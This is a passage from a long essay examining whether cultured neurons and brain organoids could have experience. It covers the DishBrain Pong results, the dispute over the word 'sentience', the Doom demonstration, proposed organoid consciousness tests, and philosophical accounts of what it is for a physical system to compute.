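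So receiving the ball's position didn't help much without consequences for missing it. But some of the gain over rest has nothing to do with neurons. In a separate comparison, Kagan and colleagues tested dishes of kidney cells, which don't fire, and dishes of plain fluid. With stimulation on, rallies were longer than at rest by 19% for the kidney cells, 14% for the fluid and 45% for cortical cells. Traces of the stimulation may have reached the recording electrodes. The 21% gain with silent feedback is hardly more than the kidney cells' 19%, so only the result with full feedback is well above what the apparatus might produce by itself.

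The free energy explanation got mixed support. Kagan and colleagues measured how unpredictable the cultures' own firing was, as a stand-in for surprise. It was lower during play than at rest and rose after the random noise, as they had predicted. But when adjusted for the number of spikes, it rose even more after silence. If cultures learn to avoid whatever raises this measure, they should have learned at least as well with silence as with noise, and they didn't. Kagan and colleagues point out that the next ball also sets off in a random direction after a silence, so missing still leads to something unpredictable. They call the results supportive but not conclusive.

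They also mention a more ordinary explanation. Rapid firing tends to strengthen connections between neurons, so the regular burst after a hit could preserve the pattern of activity that had just moved the paddle to the right place. Noise after a miss could break up the pattern that had moved it to the wrong place. Over many balls, this would favour useful patterns even if the neurons had no general tendency to avoid surprise. No condition included strong but regular pulses after a miss, which would have helped to separate the two explanations because the noise differed from the other signals in strength as well as in predictability.

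The learning itself is believable whichever explanation is right. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study* (2022), the neuroscientist Tara Spires-Jones, who was not involved in the work, called it robust. She found the result unsurprising because networks of neurons in the brain learn this way, and described what the dishes did as "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses".

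### The argument over "sentience"

The words "and exhibit sentience" in the paper's title caused the trouble. Few people would have objected to *In vitro neurons learn*. In March 2023 *Neuron*, the journal that had published the experiment, printed a two-page letter from 30 researchers, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote it, and the others commented on it and signed. The researchers defended the scientific community's widespread negative reaction as legitimate and questioned the central claim that a single layer of neurons can display intelligent and sentient behaviour.

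Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied to this and to several other charges, including that they had oversold the work to create "media buzz". They said they had meant the word to be "deflationary". In the literature on the free energy principle, familiar words have narrow technical meanings. "Surprise" is the quantity defined above, a "belief" is a probability distribution, and "sentient" describes the adaptive responsiveness they had defined in the original paper. They added that researchers had already counted at least 71 definitions of intelligence, and suggested that future papers include glossaries.

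A technical definition can justify using "sentience" in the body of a paper, where readers can find the definition, but it is a poor defence of using the word in a title. Most people read the title without the paper, and almost all of them will take "sentience" to suggest feeling. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) also quotes stronger language from the company itself, a 2021 post in which Cortical Labs described its creation as "An entirely new mode of being".

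Balci and colleagues also complained about missing citations, and Kagan and colleagues accepted that they had left those works out of their introduction for lack of space. The omission matters because they had claimed in the original paper to be the first to establish goal-directed behaviour in cultured neurons. Its own reference list includes a 2008 paper by Bakkum, Chao and Potter on shaping the behaviour of a cortical network "in a goal-directed learning task". The idea of training a culture through a closed loop was not new, though DishBrain had more elaborate controls than a simple demonstration would need.

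The following year, some of the same researchers invited scientists, philosophers and others to agree on definitions for a list of disputed terms (Kagan, Mahlis and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a nomenclature consensus for diverse intelligent systems*). They proposed the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. If the experts still disagreed about a term, a weighted vote would decide.

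They also proposed that authors say whether a term they use refers to something measurable. "Learning" can, because researchers can define it as a change in behaviour and look for that change. "Phenomenal consciousness" usually doesn't, since there is no robust measure of it. Labelling terms this way would have prevented much of the confusion over DishBrain and made clear that the experiment measured nothing about experience. Researchers can vote on what to call a culture that adapts to its input, but they can't settle by vote whether it feels anything.

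### A thermostat that meets the definition

Kagan and colleagues define sentience by two requirements. The system must learn how the world affects it and how it affects the world. It must also work out from its input when to act and what its action will do.

An ordinary thermostat fails because it never learns, but many modern ones learn how fast a house warms up. Suppose a thermostat has to bring a room from 17 °C to 20 °C by 7:00 and estimates that the heater warms the room by 2 °C an hour. It starts the heater at 5:30. On a cold morning the room doesn't reach 20 °C until 7:30, so it warmed by only 1.5 °C an hour. The thermostat averages the two rates, gets 1.75 °C an hour, and starts the heater at about 5:17 on the next such morning.

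This device has changed an internal number based on what its sensor registered after it acted. It uses that number and the current temperature to predict what the heater will do, and the prediction determines when it acts. It seems to meet both requirements. It also keeps its estimate overnight, whereas the cultures did not reliably keep what they had learned.

Kagan and colleagues could accept that the thermostat is sentient in their sense. This wouldn't be absurd, because their sense doesn't include feeling, and McCarthy accepted something similar about belief. But then sentience in this sense gives no more reason to worry about the culture's welfare than about the thermostat's.

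They could instead exclude the thermostat by requiring that a system organise itself, as living cells do and a factory-built device doesn't. This would be a natural addition, since the free energy principle is about self-organising systems. But a culture would then meet the requirement by being alive, whether or not it had ever played Pong. Requiring more complicated learning would exclude this thermostat but not a more elaborate machine.

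### Whether the noise could be unpleasant

Milford and colleagues connect the free energy principle to feeling in a different way. They leave open which theory of consciousness is correct and ask what would follow from the one that best fits the experimenters' own assumptions. The neuropsychologist Mark Solms has developed such a theory with Karl Friston, who also co-wrote the Pong paper. Solms holds that rising uncertainty feels unpleasant and falling uncertainty feels pleasant. If he is right, and if the theory applies to a dish, the four seconds of random pulses after every miss might be unpleasant for the culture.

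That would be a disturbing way to train anything. But Solms and Friston don't say that every system that reduces prediction errors is conscious, and Milford and colleagues agree that consciousness would require more complexity and doubt that a million neurons are enough. Without a requirement like this, the theory would also apply to the learning thermostat, which reduces its error every time it corrects its estimate.

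Milford and colleagues then consider the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's four conditions for suffering. The system must be conscious. It must have a model of itself, so that a bad state is its own. It must have preferences that can be frustrated, and it must be unable to recognise the bad state as merely a representation. They think it "not entirely unreasonable" to consider attributing a rudimentary self-model to DishBrain, because self-models help organisms to adapt and DishBrain adapts.

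This is the weakest step in their argument. A self-model may help an animal adapt, but the learning thermostat adapts without one, and the cells could have done so too, by strengthening useful connections. Their improved play is therefore weak evidence of a self-model. Milford and colleagues conclude that there is no clear evidence of suffering in DishBrain. They still want strict limits on the number and type of neurons in such experiments and on how long the experiments last, mainly because later systems could be much more complex.

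### From Pong to Doom

In 2025, Cortical Labs put DishBrain's successor on sale, the CL1, which customers can program themselves. The company planned to begin shipping the units that June, according to Tom's Hardware's *200,000 living human neurons on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom*. In February 2026, it released a video of a CL1 with about 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player walks through a maze and shoots monsters. The cells played "not very well", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A Clump of Human Brain Cells on a Computer Chip*.

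The setup is similar to the one for Pong. Software turns the view of the maze into patterns of stimulation and the cells' firing into moves. In Futurism's *This is Your Brain Playing Doom*, the company's technology chief, David Hogan, explains that the character shoots if the neurons fire in a specific pattern.

The important difference between the Pong experiment and the Doom demonstration is in the decoder, the software that reads the neurons' firing. The Pong decoder followed a fixed rule, apart from the scaling, while the Doom decoder learned. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, cites a warning from the notes that Sean Cole, an independent researcher, published with the Doom code. Cole writes that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", which is the part of a game-playing program that chooses the moves. The software may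 therefore learn to play while making little use of the cells.

Suppose turning left and shooting often is a good tactic in a particular room of Doom. If the training changes the decoder whenever a move raises the score, the decoder can come to favour that tactic regardless of what the neurons do. The score would then go up, and a viewer would think the human brain cells were getting better at the game.

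Cole included settings that let others check for this by removing the cells' contribution. If the score stays the same, the cells weren't needed, and if it falls, they were contributing something, though it might be very simple. Neurons near a stimulated electrode tend to fire, so a culture can pass a signal about a monster's position from the input to the decoder much as a wire would. To show that the cells had learned, someone would have to hold the decoder fixed and find that play still improved, with controls like those for Pong.

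Cortical Labs announced the result in a video, not in a journal article with measurements like those for DishBrain. The demonstration shows that the CL1 can connect living neurons to a complicated game, but it is not yet good evidence that the neurons learned the game. If software handled the difficult parts of Doom, we can't conclude anything about the cells from the fact that Doom is harder than Pong.

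### What learning says about experience

The Pong experiment provides reasonable evidence that cultured neurons can learn, at least for a few minutes. Such learning would be evidence of experience only if a culture that has experience is more likely to learn than one that doesn't.

The learning doesn't seem to be evidence of experience. Spires-Jones found the result unsurprising because connected neurons change their firing in response to input and feedback. That prediction is about synapses, and someone certain that the dish felt nothing would make it too. In the formula given earlier for revising probabilities, the two likelihoods are therefore about equal, so the learning leaves the odds of experience roughly unchanged.

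Machines without neurons can also learn Pong. Scientific American noted when the experiment appeared that algorithms from the AI company DeepMind had mastered the game many years earlier. Those programs played far better than DishBrain, so anyone who infers experience from success at Pong should infer it in them first. The Pong scores don't support the further premise that learning shows experience only when neurons do it.

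Even in the human brain, useful responses don't always come with experience. People with blindsight, caused by damage to the visual cortex, can respond to things they say they don't see. Milford and colleagues report that the DishBrain team cited such patients when distinguishing responsiveness from consciousness. These cases show that an accurate response to a stimulus is weak evidence that anyone experienced it. They don't show that a whole system could learn without any experience, because the patients are otherwise conscious and have billions of neurons.

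Some theories tie experience to how flexibly an animal learns, for example whether it can use what it has learned in a new situation. DishBrain does poorly by this standard because its cultures learned one game with one fixed arrangement of inputs and outputs, and nobody showed that they could transfer what they learned to another. A culture that could do this might be better evidence of experience, but software that learns flexibly would then raise the same question.

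Failure would not have been evidence against experience either, since a being without memory could still feel pain. If something in the dish did have feelings, it might have had them from the first minute, when the neurons were playing worse than the fluid.

An identical culture that was never connected to a game has the same cells and much the same connections as the one that learned Pong, so the case that it has experience is nearly as strong.

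## Testing living neural tissue for experience

If learning Pong adds so little, any case for experience in a dish has to rest on the tissue's cells, their arrangement and whatever they exchange signals with. Most researchers who look at it this way think present tissue has no experience. *Ethical Challenges and Governance Strategies for Microphysiological Systems Technology* describes this as the prevailing ethical consensus about organoids. In *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that people who hold this view are far too sure of it.

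### What a dish or an organoid lacks

In *Why brain organoids are not conscious yet*, Kosik (2024) first argues that organoid cells don't mature fully. He also warns against matching organoids to stages of pregnancy, as researchers sometimes do when they say that one corresponds to a fetal brain at 20 weeks or more. The genes that time development run on separate schedules, so a small piece of tissue may be more mature in one respect than in another. Immaturity counts at least as much against experience in flat cultures, whose cells are often only weeks old. But nobody knows how mature a neuron has to be before it can contribute to experience. Newborns also have immature neurons, and few people now doubt that newborns feel pain.

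Organoids also lack much of the brain's architecture. Kosik stresses the upper layers of the cortex, which grew thicker during human evolution and contain elaborate local circuits. Organoids don't reproduce the enlarged zone of dividing cells that supplies those layers. In a debate that Wood and colleagues summarise, Greely says that organoids have no two-sided cortex with distinct lobes, no cerebellum and no hippocampus, which people need to form new memories.

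People can remain conscious after losing the cerebellum, both hippocampi, or one whole hemisphere of the cortex (though not all of these at once), so missing parts don't by themselves show that organoids lack experience. The objection has to be that organoids lack some particular arrangement that experience needs, and theorists disagree about which one. A flat culture is less likely than an organoid to have it, because its cells connect without forming layers or regions.

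Kosik points out that most organoids grow without blood vessels, so nutrients don't reach the middle, and the core often has no cells. Flat cultures don't have this problem because their cells lie directly under the nutrient fluid.

Kosik points out that a fetal brain gets blood from a beating heart, hunger signals from the gut and, once the fetus moves, feedback from its own movements. An organoid has never had any of these. He calls this a "fatal flaw" for anyone who thinks that the mind depends on an interacting body. The philosophers James Croxford and Tim Bayne argue similarly in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness* (2024) that consciousness depends on embodiment and on representation, and that an organoid without senses or muscles is not a plausible candidate on either ground.

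Kosik illustrates what a dish of neurons lacks with the example of a paralysed person who controls a robotic arm. Electrodes record a few neurons, which needn't be the ones that would normally move the person's arm. The person learns to activate them by thinking about the movement. The thought involves much of the brain, and the recorded neurons only pass on its result. An electrode array can let a dish move a paddle in much the same way, but the dish has nothing comparable to the thought.

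These objections apply to both flat cultures and organoids. Connecting a culture to Pong gave it an input and an output, but Kosik finds it hard to see how the cells could interpret the feedback as success or failure. Some organoids have a natural kind of input. *Advances and applications of brain organoids in central nervous system disorders* describes organoids that lived for more than nine months and grew light-responsive cells resembling the eye's photoreceptors. But without a lens, the light could not form a clear image, and the organoids could not change what light reached them.

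### Whether the sceptics are too confident

Wood and colleagues accept most of these facts, but they think nobody knows enough about consciousness to draw the sceptics' conclusions from them with confidence. Some sceptics say organoids will never be conscious, others that they won't be for the foreseeable future, and others that any consciousness would be too rudimentary to matter much. Wood and colleagues add that biologists used to doubt that human brain development could happen outside an embryo, and organoids proved them wrong. Laboratories are already working on organoids with blood vessels, microglia (the brain's immune cells) and distinct cortical layers.

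Organoids already have some features that are cited as evidence of experience. Their electrical rhythms resemble those of premature babies, and they contain markers of regions that researchers associate with consciousness, although these are scattered and lack the layout of a real brain. The similar rhythms are weak evidence. They could simply reflect how immature neurons fire, and they would support experience in an organoid only if we knew that the same rhythms went with experience in the babies.

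Wood and colleagues argue mainly from development. Heart organoids start to beat on their own once they are mature enough, and brain organoids build ordered networks from their own genetic programme. They ask why consciousness should be the one function that never appears, and they want sceptics to justify saying it won't. But a single heart muscle cell can already beat, so it is no surprise that a clump of them does. Whether a single neuron has anything comparable to contribute is part of the dispute. The genetic programme also needs a surrounding embryo to produce a whole brain. It is fair to ask sceptics for a justification, but if they can't give one, the question is still open, and that is no reason to think consciousness is likely.

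Much of the argument is about the future. Kosik's title ends in "yet", and he leaves open whether a more perfect organoid would be conscious. Wood and colleagues limit their claim to organoids that contain several brain regions and to assembloids. They exclude single-region organoids unless they are connected to others. So even their defence of the possibility doesn't cover a flat layer of cortical cells like the one that played Pong.

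Theories of consciousness differ on which neural tissue could have experience. *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* (Owen, Huang and Duclos, 2023) considers workspace theory, integrated information theory and the temporal circuit hypothesis. On Wood and colleagues' reading, integrated information theory does not require outside input, and signals spreading between the regions of an organoid could begin to satisfy workspace theory. A temporal theory, based on how a brain tracks the state of its surroundings, would exclude most organoids because it requires input from the body and from outside. Kosik doubts that present organoids satisfy any major theory, with integrated information theory as a "possible, albeit dubious" exception. Integrated information theory is also the only one of the three under which a flat culture has much chance of having experience.

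### Islands of awareness

Whether an isolated organoid could have experience depends partly on whether any isolated neural tissue could. In 2020, Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini introduced the term "islands of awareness" for conscious states that sensory input doesn't shape and movement can't express. They considered brains kept alive outside the head, organoids, and surgically disconnected hemispheres.

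To treat some severe epilepsies, surgeons disconnect a damaged hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. The patient talks and moves using the other hemisphere and can't tell anyone whether the disconnected one has experiences. In 2025, a group that included Massimini reported recordings from children after this operation. While the children were awake, the disconnected cortex produced slow waves like those of deep sleep. This suggests that isolated cortex, without the signals that normally arouse it, may fall into a state with little or no experience. The bursts and silences of a flat culture look more like these slow waves than like waking activity. But slow waves don't prove that experience is absent, since some people woken from deep sleep report dreams.

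Wood and colleagues give dreams and pain in lost limbs as examples of experience without matching input. Both examples involve brains that once received normal input, so past input might be essential even if present input is unnecessary. *Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation* separates past from present input, arguing that a brain revived after death is a likelier candidate for consciousness than an organoid because the senses shaped the brain's circuits during life.

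Kosik goes further and says that an organoid isn't an island of awareness because it has nothing to be aware of. That seems hasty, because if there were something it was like to be the organoid, it would have experience, whether or not the experience was about anything outside it. Some people born without a limb feel a phantom one, so at least part of an experience can lack a matching sensory history, although these people have the rest of a body. Kosik also reports that organoids develop structured activity without any sensory experience to shape it. Some cells form a stable backbone that marks each burst of activity, while others vary and might be free to take part in learning. He asks whether a framework that is ready to encode experience, but has none to encode, could be conscious, and leaves the question open.

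A method nicknamed "zap and zip" could provide some evidence. In people, researchers stimulate the cortex with a magnetic pulse, record the response across the brain, convert the recording into a string of digits and measure how far it can be compressed. Responses from waking brains compress less than those from anaesthetised brains because they are more widespread and less repetitive. Kosik suggests that an electrode grid could deliver the pulse and record the response in an organoid, but says that nobody has such data. Even with data, researchers could compare the results only with human scores, and a score that separates waking from anaesthesia in a human brain may be meaningless for a few million cells.

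### Older organoids and tissue inside animals

The objection that organoids are immature has weakened as they have grown older. Press.lv's *Компьютер из человеческих клеток* reports that Paola Arlotta's laboratory at Harvard has organoids more than seven years old, each with up to two million cells. The article's comparison of five-year-old organoids to a preschool child's brain is misleading, because cells can mature without being arranged as they are in a child. Undark is more careful, reporting that after nine months organoids show some characteristics that brain cells usually have only after birth. A five-year-old organoid has more mature cells than a young one, but it has developed without a body for all five years.

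Transplants address that problem. In one experiment Kosik describes, researchers put human cortical organoids into the part of newborn rats' brains that handles touch. The rats' neurons connected to the human ones, which then responded to sensory input. By activating the human cells with light, the researchers could make the rats seek a reward. According to 5-tv.ru's *Научат думать?*, researchers have also put human organoids into mouse embryos, where the cells formed connections with the mouse tissue.

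Human tissue transplanted into a rodent has a blood supply, sensory input and some influence on behaviour, so several of the standard objections no longer apply. But the rodent almost certainly had experience already. If touching its whiskers makes human neurons fire, those neurons most likely contribute to what the animal feels. Kosik therefore reverses the usual question and asks how the organoid affects the animal's consciousness. Because the transplants show that neurons grown in a dish can function as part of a conscious brain, it is hard to argue that the cells themselves are the wrong kind to support experience, but this doesn't establish that they had any experience before the transplant.

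### A pain pathway that responds to chilli

The preparation that people find most disturbing came from Sergiu Pașca's laboratory at Stanford University. His team joined four organoids to model the route that pain signals take from sensory nerves through the spinal cord and thalamus to the cortex, then applied capsaicin, the substance that makes chilli peppers burn. Press.lv describes activity flaring up in one organoid and spreading until all four were active in synchrony. Introducing a mutation linked to increased pain sensitivity made the synchrony stronger.

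Capsaicin opens a channel in sensory neurons that also opens at temperatures above about 43 °C. The sensory organoid therefore contains something like a biological thermometer, connected by living neurons to a piece of cortex. The response to capsaicin shows that signals travel along this connection.

KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* (2026) quotes the bioethicist Alta Charo, who says that the arrangement sounds disturbing until you understand that it lacks the circuitry to feel pain. Pașca's team has also denied that it feels pain, arguing that other brain centres would have to process the signals before they became unpleasant. General anaesthesia supports this distinction between receiving signals and feeling pain. When a surgeon cuts an anaesthetised patient, the sensory nerves still fire and the spinal cord receives their signals, but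 as far as anyone can tell the patient feels nothing.

It is less clear which circuitry is missing. ETV Bharat's *Could Consciousness Begin Deep In The Brain?* (2026) describes Marshall Devor and Mark Baron's hypothesis that the feeling of pain depends on the brainstem. Extensive damage to the cortex usually leaves pain intact or even makes it worse, while damage to particular parts of the brainstem causes coma. If Devor and Baron are right, a cortical organoid at the end of the chain wouldn't be enough for pain, even with more cortex added. Kathuria's assembloid, which includes a brainstem organoid, would then deserve closer attention, though an organoid that models some features of the brainstem may not do what a brainstem does. Their proposal is still a hypothesis, so Charo's conclusion is more secure than any particular explanation of it.

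### Eight tests with sequences of pulses

Lucia Melloni of Ruhr University Bochum and Stanislas Dehaene proposed a way to test living neural tissue for experience in a special issue of *Neuron* on 11 November 2026. Weiler (2026) reports in *Wie man testen kann, ob Gehirn-Organoide Bewusstsein besitzen* that Melloni doesn't believe present brain organoids are conscious, but thinks future ones might be and wants tests ready before then.

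According to 5-tv.ru, there are eight tests of differing complexity. Experimenters would repeat a sequence of electrical pulses until the tissue could have learned it, then change the sequence and record whether the tissue's activity reflects the change. Each test requires a certain level of processing, and some of those levels accompany conscious perception in humans. Characteristic responses in several tests would be a reason to investigate further.

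The method comes from studies in which people listen to sounds. In one example, a person repeatedly hears "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu". The final "bu" differs from the sounds just before it, and a brain can register that difference even if the listener isn't paying attention. After several repetitions, the listener expects the "bu". If the next group is "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba", all five sounds are the same, but the last one is a surprise. To detect this break in the pattern, a brain has to keep track of the pattern over several seconds.

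Tristan Bekinschtein, Dehaene and others used this design in 2009. A change within a group produced an early response even in distracted listeners. A violation of the longer pattern produced a later and more widespread response, but only in people who had noticed the pattern. Most patients who showed no sign of awareness after brain damage lacked the later response. The match between this response and awareness isn't perfect, because other researchers reported in 2015 that some comatose patients' brains also detected violations of the longer pattern.

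The design can also work on a small scale. In lecture slides, Dehaene (2026) describes a version with pictures, in which neurons in the prefrontal cortex encoded the identity of each item in the sequence. The recordings covered a patch four millimetres square, about as wide as a large organoid. But that patch was part of a working brain, and its activity depended on the rest of that brain.

Organoids may manage some of the simpler steps. In a University of Bristol experiment, a computer turned Braille letters into patterns of pulses, and an organoid responded with letter-specific activity in 60% of cases. Connecting several organoids improved the accuracy. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Mini-Gehirne "lesen" Brailleschrift* adds that the experiment didn't show whether organoids can learn. Starr (2026) reports in *Scientists Connected 3 Human Mini-Brains in a Dish* that three connected organoids learned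 something that other organoids couldn't. Noticing when a learned pattern fails requires more than telling signals apart or even learning a sequence.

Omitted pulses matter because synaptic fatigue can produce a response that looks like surprise. Suppose one electrode fires four times and a second electrode then fires once. The cells near the first respond less each time because their synapses run short of transmitter, while those near the second have not been depleted and respond strongly. The last pulse therefore gets a large response even if the tissue had not predicted another pulse from the first electrode. This is a real possibility, since *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids* (2026) deals with this kind of weakening under repeated stimulation.

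If the experimenter leaves out the last pulse, fresh cells have nothing to respond to. If the tissue still fires when the pulse was due, the timing must come from something the earlier pulses left behind. A response to a missing pulse is therefore much better evidence of prediction than a response to a new pulse.

Prediction of this kind can be very simple, however. In 2007, Greg Schwartz and colleagues showed regular flashes of light to isolated retinas from salamanders and mice. When the flashes stopped, some cells fired at about the time the next flash was due. A retina in a dish can therefore respond to an omitted stimulus, but hardly anyone thinks it consciously notices the missing flash.

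### A circuit that notices a missing pulse

A small electronic circuit can detect the longer pattern as well. A shift register is a row of one-bit memory cells, and at every tick of a clock each cell passes its bit to the next. The circuit stores "ba" as 0 and "bu" as 1, ignores the pauses between groups, and receives one sound per tick, so fifteen cells hold the last three groups of five. A few logic gates compare each new sound with the sounds 5, 10 and 15 ticks earlier, and signal an error if it differs from at least two of those three.

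The gates signal no error while "ba-ba-ba-ba-bu" repeats. If a group ends in "ba", the new bit is 0 while the three earlier ones are all 1, so the gates signal an error. At the end of the next normal group, the earlier bits are two 1s and a 0, so the majority is still 1 and there is no false alarm. A second row of fifteen cells can store whether a sound arrived, which lets the same method detect an omission. The total memory is 30 bits, less than four bytes.

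An engineer has matched the circuit's clock to the sounds and built in the group length of five, both of which a culture or an organoid would have to learn. Within those limits, the circuit learns any pattern after three repetitions, and it responds to "ba-ba-ba-ba-ba" only when that group is unexpected. If detecting such violations were enough for experience, a manufacturer could give a thermometer experience by adding this circuit for a fraction of a cent.

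Melloni and Dehaene can reply that they designed the tests for neural tissue. That reply assumes that tissue that passes does so in roughly the way a human brain does, and has the other abilities that normally accompany noticing a pattern. A person who notices a pattern can also remember it, describe it and act on it. Neither the circuit nor the retina can, and the retina is made of neurons, so being made of neurons isn't enough to justify the assumption. The assumption is more reasonable for an assembloid with several connected regions than for a flat culture, but Kosik and Wood and colleagues disagree about how closely an assembloid resembles a brain.

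Dehaene also can't dismiss the circuit for being made of silicon, because he and Naccache call their account of consciousness purely computational. He can say that detecting the violation is only a sign of the broadcasting that matters, and that the circuit doesn't broadcast its error signal to anything. In that case, experimenters should also check whether an organoid's response spreads and persists, and whether other parts of the tissue use it.

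Even the human evidence may be less direct than it seems. The Brighter Side's *As AI systems evolve could they really become conscious?* describes an analysis by Hakwan Lau and colleagues, also in *Neuron*. They argue that experiments meant to isolate consciousness often change how well the brain processes a stimulus overall. The comparison between attentive and distracted listeners may have the same flaw, so the later response might reflect thorough processing rather than experience.

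If an organoid passes the harder tests, we should be somewhat less sure that it has no experience, mainly if it resembles a brain in other ways. Failing those tests, like failing at Pong, should barely change our confidence.

### Precaution

Researchers can take precautions before a decisive test exists. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposes treating a system as a "sentience candidate" when the evidence makes it a realistic possibility that the system can feel, and taking precautions in proportion to the risk. For organoids, his main warning sign is a working brainstem that regulates arousal and produces cycles of sleep and waking, which a flat cortical culture doesn't have. In November 2025, Pașca brought scientists, ethicists, patient advocates and journalists to Asilomar in California, where geneticists had drawn up their first ethical guidelines fifty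 years earlier. The bioethicist Insoo Hyun planned to raise the worry that large arrays of organoids built for computing might spontaneously gain some features of a brain (Zimmer, 2025). KIOS reports that those at the meeting agreed on keeping the public informed, and that bioethicists pressed for guardrails on consent. People who give skin cells to a laboratory may not expect them to become neural tissue, and researchers can ask their permission now without knowing whether the tissue can feel.

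## Whether computing with experience differs from computing without it

Dehaene and Naccache think that consciousness is purely computational. A thermometer also computes in the everyday sense, since its chip works out a temperature from a voltage. If both claims are right, only some computing comes with experience, and we could ask whether a culture of neurons does that kind. But first we need to know what makes a physical object compute anything, which is hard to say.

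### What it takes to compute

On the simplest account, an object performs a computation if we can pair its physical states with the computation's abstract states so that the physical states occur in the same order as the abstract ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms by three degrees in the morning sun. If we label its four successive temperatures 0, 1, 0 and 1, the rock counts as a NOT gate (a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) whose output feeds back into its input.

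The philosopher Hilary Putnam proposed an account of this kind in the 1960s, but in 1988 he argued that it excludes almost nothing. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains his proof. Between 12:00 and 12:07, any rock is slightly changed by light and gravity from outside, so it is never in exactly the same total state twice, and we can label its seven one-minute stages however we like. If we call the odd-numbered stages A and the even-numbered ones B, the rock has run a machine that alternates between A and B. With other labels, it could count as running any other machine with a finite number of states and no inputs. Searle similarly claimed that his wall runs the word processor WordStar under the right interpretation. If experience came from running the right program, rocks and walls would have it, along with thermometers and dishes of neurons.

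Chalmers replies that a computation includes what would have happened if things had gone differently. A calculator adding 2 and 3 would have shown 9 if someone had entered 4 and 5 instead. Putnam's labels fit only what the rock happened to do. If a cloud had passed at 12:03, the rock would have gone through other states, which have no labels.

Chalmers himself shows that this reply needs strengthening. Suppose an object contains a clock (a part that reliably runs through a series of different states) and a dial (a part that stays wherever someone sets it). Then, for any finite machine without inputs, we can label the object's states to match both what the machine does and what it would have done in other circumstances. A digital thermometer could qualify, with a counter for its chip's ticks as the clock and scratches on its case as the dial. Machines with inputs are harder to match, but a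 device that records all its inputs can still be labeled as any machine that gives the same outputs. If such a device always answers 0, it would count as one that tests whether each number it receives is prime and then answers 0 regardless.

Chalmers therefore divides the abstract machine into parts and calls the result a combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of values, one for each part, and its rules specify how each part's next value depends on the present values of the others. A physical system implements the automaton only if each part corresponds to a separate region of the system, and the regions affect one another as the rules require, whatever values they have. A fake implementation would need every region to keep a record of what all the others had been doing. With only three parts, it would triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47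 times its original size.

The thermometer passes this test, because its rules also hold for temperatures that nobody measures. A culture of neurons implements some automaton with thousands of parts, since whether one cell fires depends on which others have just fired. But Chalmers accepts that most physical systems, including rocks, implement at least a few trivial automata. So on his account, we can infer almost nothing about whether something has experience just from the fact that it computes.

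The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini gives a stricter, mechanistic account, in which a computer is a mechanism whose parts have functions. One of the computer's own functions is to process states according to a rule that other materials could also carry out. A rock is not a computer on this account because its parts have no functions. A stomach's parts have functions, but it is not a computer either, because digestion depends on particular chemicals.

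On this account a mechanism can compute wrongly, because it can fail to perform its function. Suppose the bit worth 64 in the thermometer's ten-bit count sticks at 0. A count of 383 becomes 319, and the display shows about 44 °C for a healthy patient. On Piccinini's account the thermometer has made an error, whereas on a purely causal account it has correctly computed a different function.

It is much harder to say whether a culture that misses a ball in Pong has computed wrongly or merely fired. Nobody designed its cells to compute, and they may have lost their evolved functions in the dish. On Piccinini's account, the thermometer is clearly a computer, but the culture may not be. Yet the culture seems to many people more likely to have experience, so their reason can't be that it is more obviously a computer.

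Neal Anderson and Piccinini added a further condition in 2024. All the physical states that count as one computational state must carry the same amount of information about what the computation will do next. The rock fails because we can tell from its exact temperature whether it is in its first 0 or its second. The thermometer's memory cells pass because 3.1 and 3.3 volts both count as 1, and knowing which voltage a cell has doesn't help us predict the next step. If we describe each neuron in a culture only as firing or silent, the culture seems to fail, since a silent cell that is close to firing is more likely to fire next than one that isn't. A more detailed description might pass, but it may have to include much of the cell's physiology.

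### Many computations in one system

Wolpert and Korbel (2026), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, distinguish computers whose designers chose in advance what each physical state stands for, such as the chip in a thermometer, from systems such as brains, single cells and insect colonies, for which a scientist has to infer or impose a reading. Their definition covers both. If φ(*y*) is the set of physical states that stand for the abstract state *y*, the system carries out the computation when

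$$f(t, t', \varphi(y)) \subseteq \varphi(g(t, t', y))$$

Here *f* gives what the physical system does between times *t* and *t*′, and *g* gives what the abstract machine does. In a memory cell, every voltage above about 2 volts might stand for 1. The condition requires that if the circuit starts at any of those voltages and runs, it ends at a voltage that stands for the abstract machine's next state.

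A single system usually meets this condition for many computations, often infinitely many. Wolpert and Korbel would exclude some of them by limiting how much computing it can take to translate between physical and abstract states. Without that limit, whoever or whatever reads the system could be doing the computing, as the software may have done in the Doom demonstration.

Even with such limits, the definition doesn't single out one computation as the one a culture is really performing. This matters if experience depends on which computation a system performs. Chalmers would attribute a mind to a system together with a particular automaton, so one physical system could have two minds if it implements two suitable automata. To decide whether a culture has a mind, we would have to check every automaton it implements, and we don't know which ones are suitable.

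Wolpert and Korbel also point out that brains constantly receive new inputs and work on overlapping tasks, whereas the machines in computing theory usually take one input and run until they finish. This difference is a poor marker of experience, because a thermostat also receives inputs continually, while a dish of neurons that isn't connected to anything receives almost none.

### Three meanings of "experiential computation"

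The claim that brains do a special, experiential kind of computation could mean that certain functions come with experience in any material. "Function" then has to refer to how the system is organised, including its parts and how the state of each depends on the others. Giving the right output for each input isn't enough, because a large enough table of stored answers could do that.

They could instead mean that the functions are ordinary but the medium is special, so that the same steps produce experience in living cells but not in silicon.

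The phrase "computing with experience" may not describe a kind of computation. Some laptops have noisy fans, but people don't say they perform a different kind of computation from silent laptops, because the noise comes from the cooling and not from the program. Experience might likewise depend on something about brains other than what they compute.

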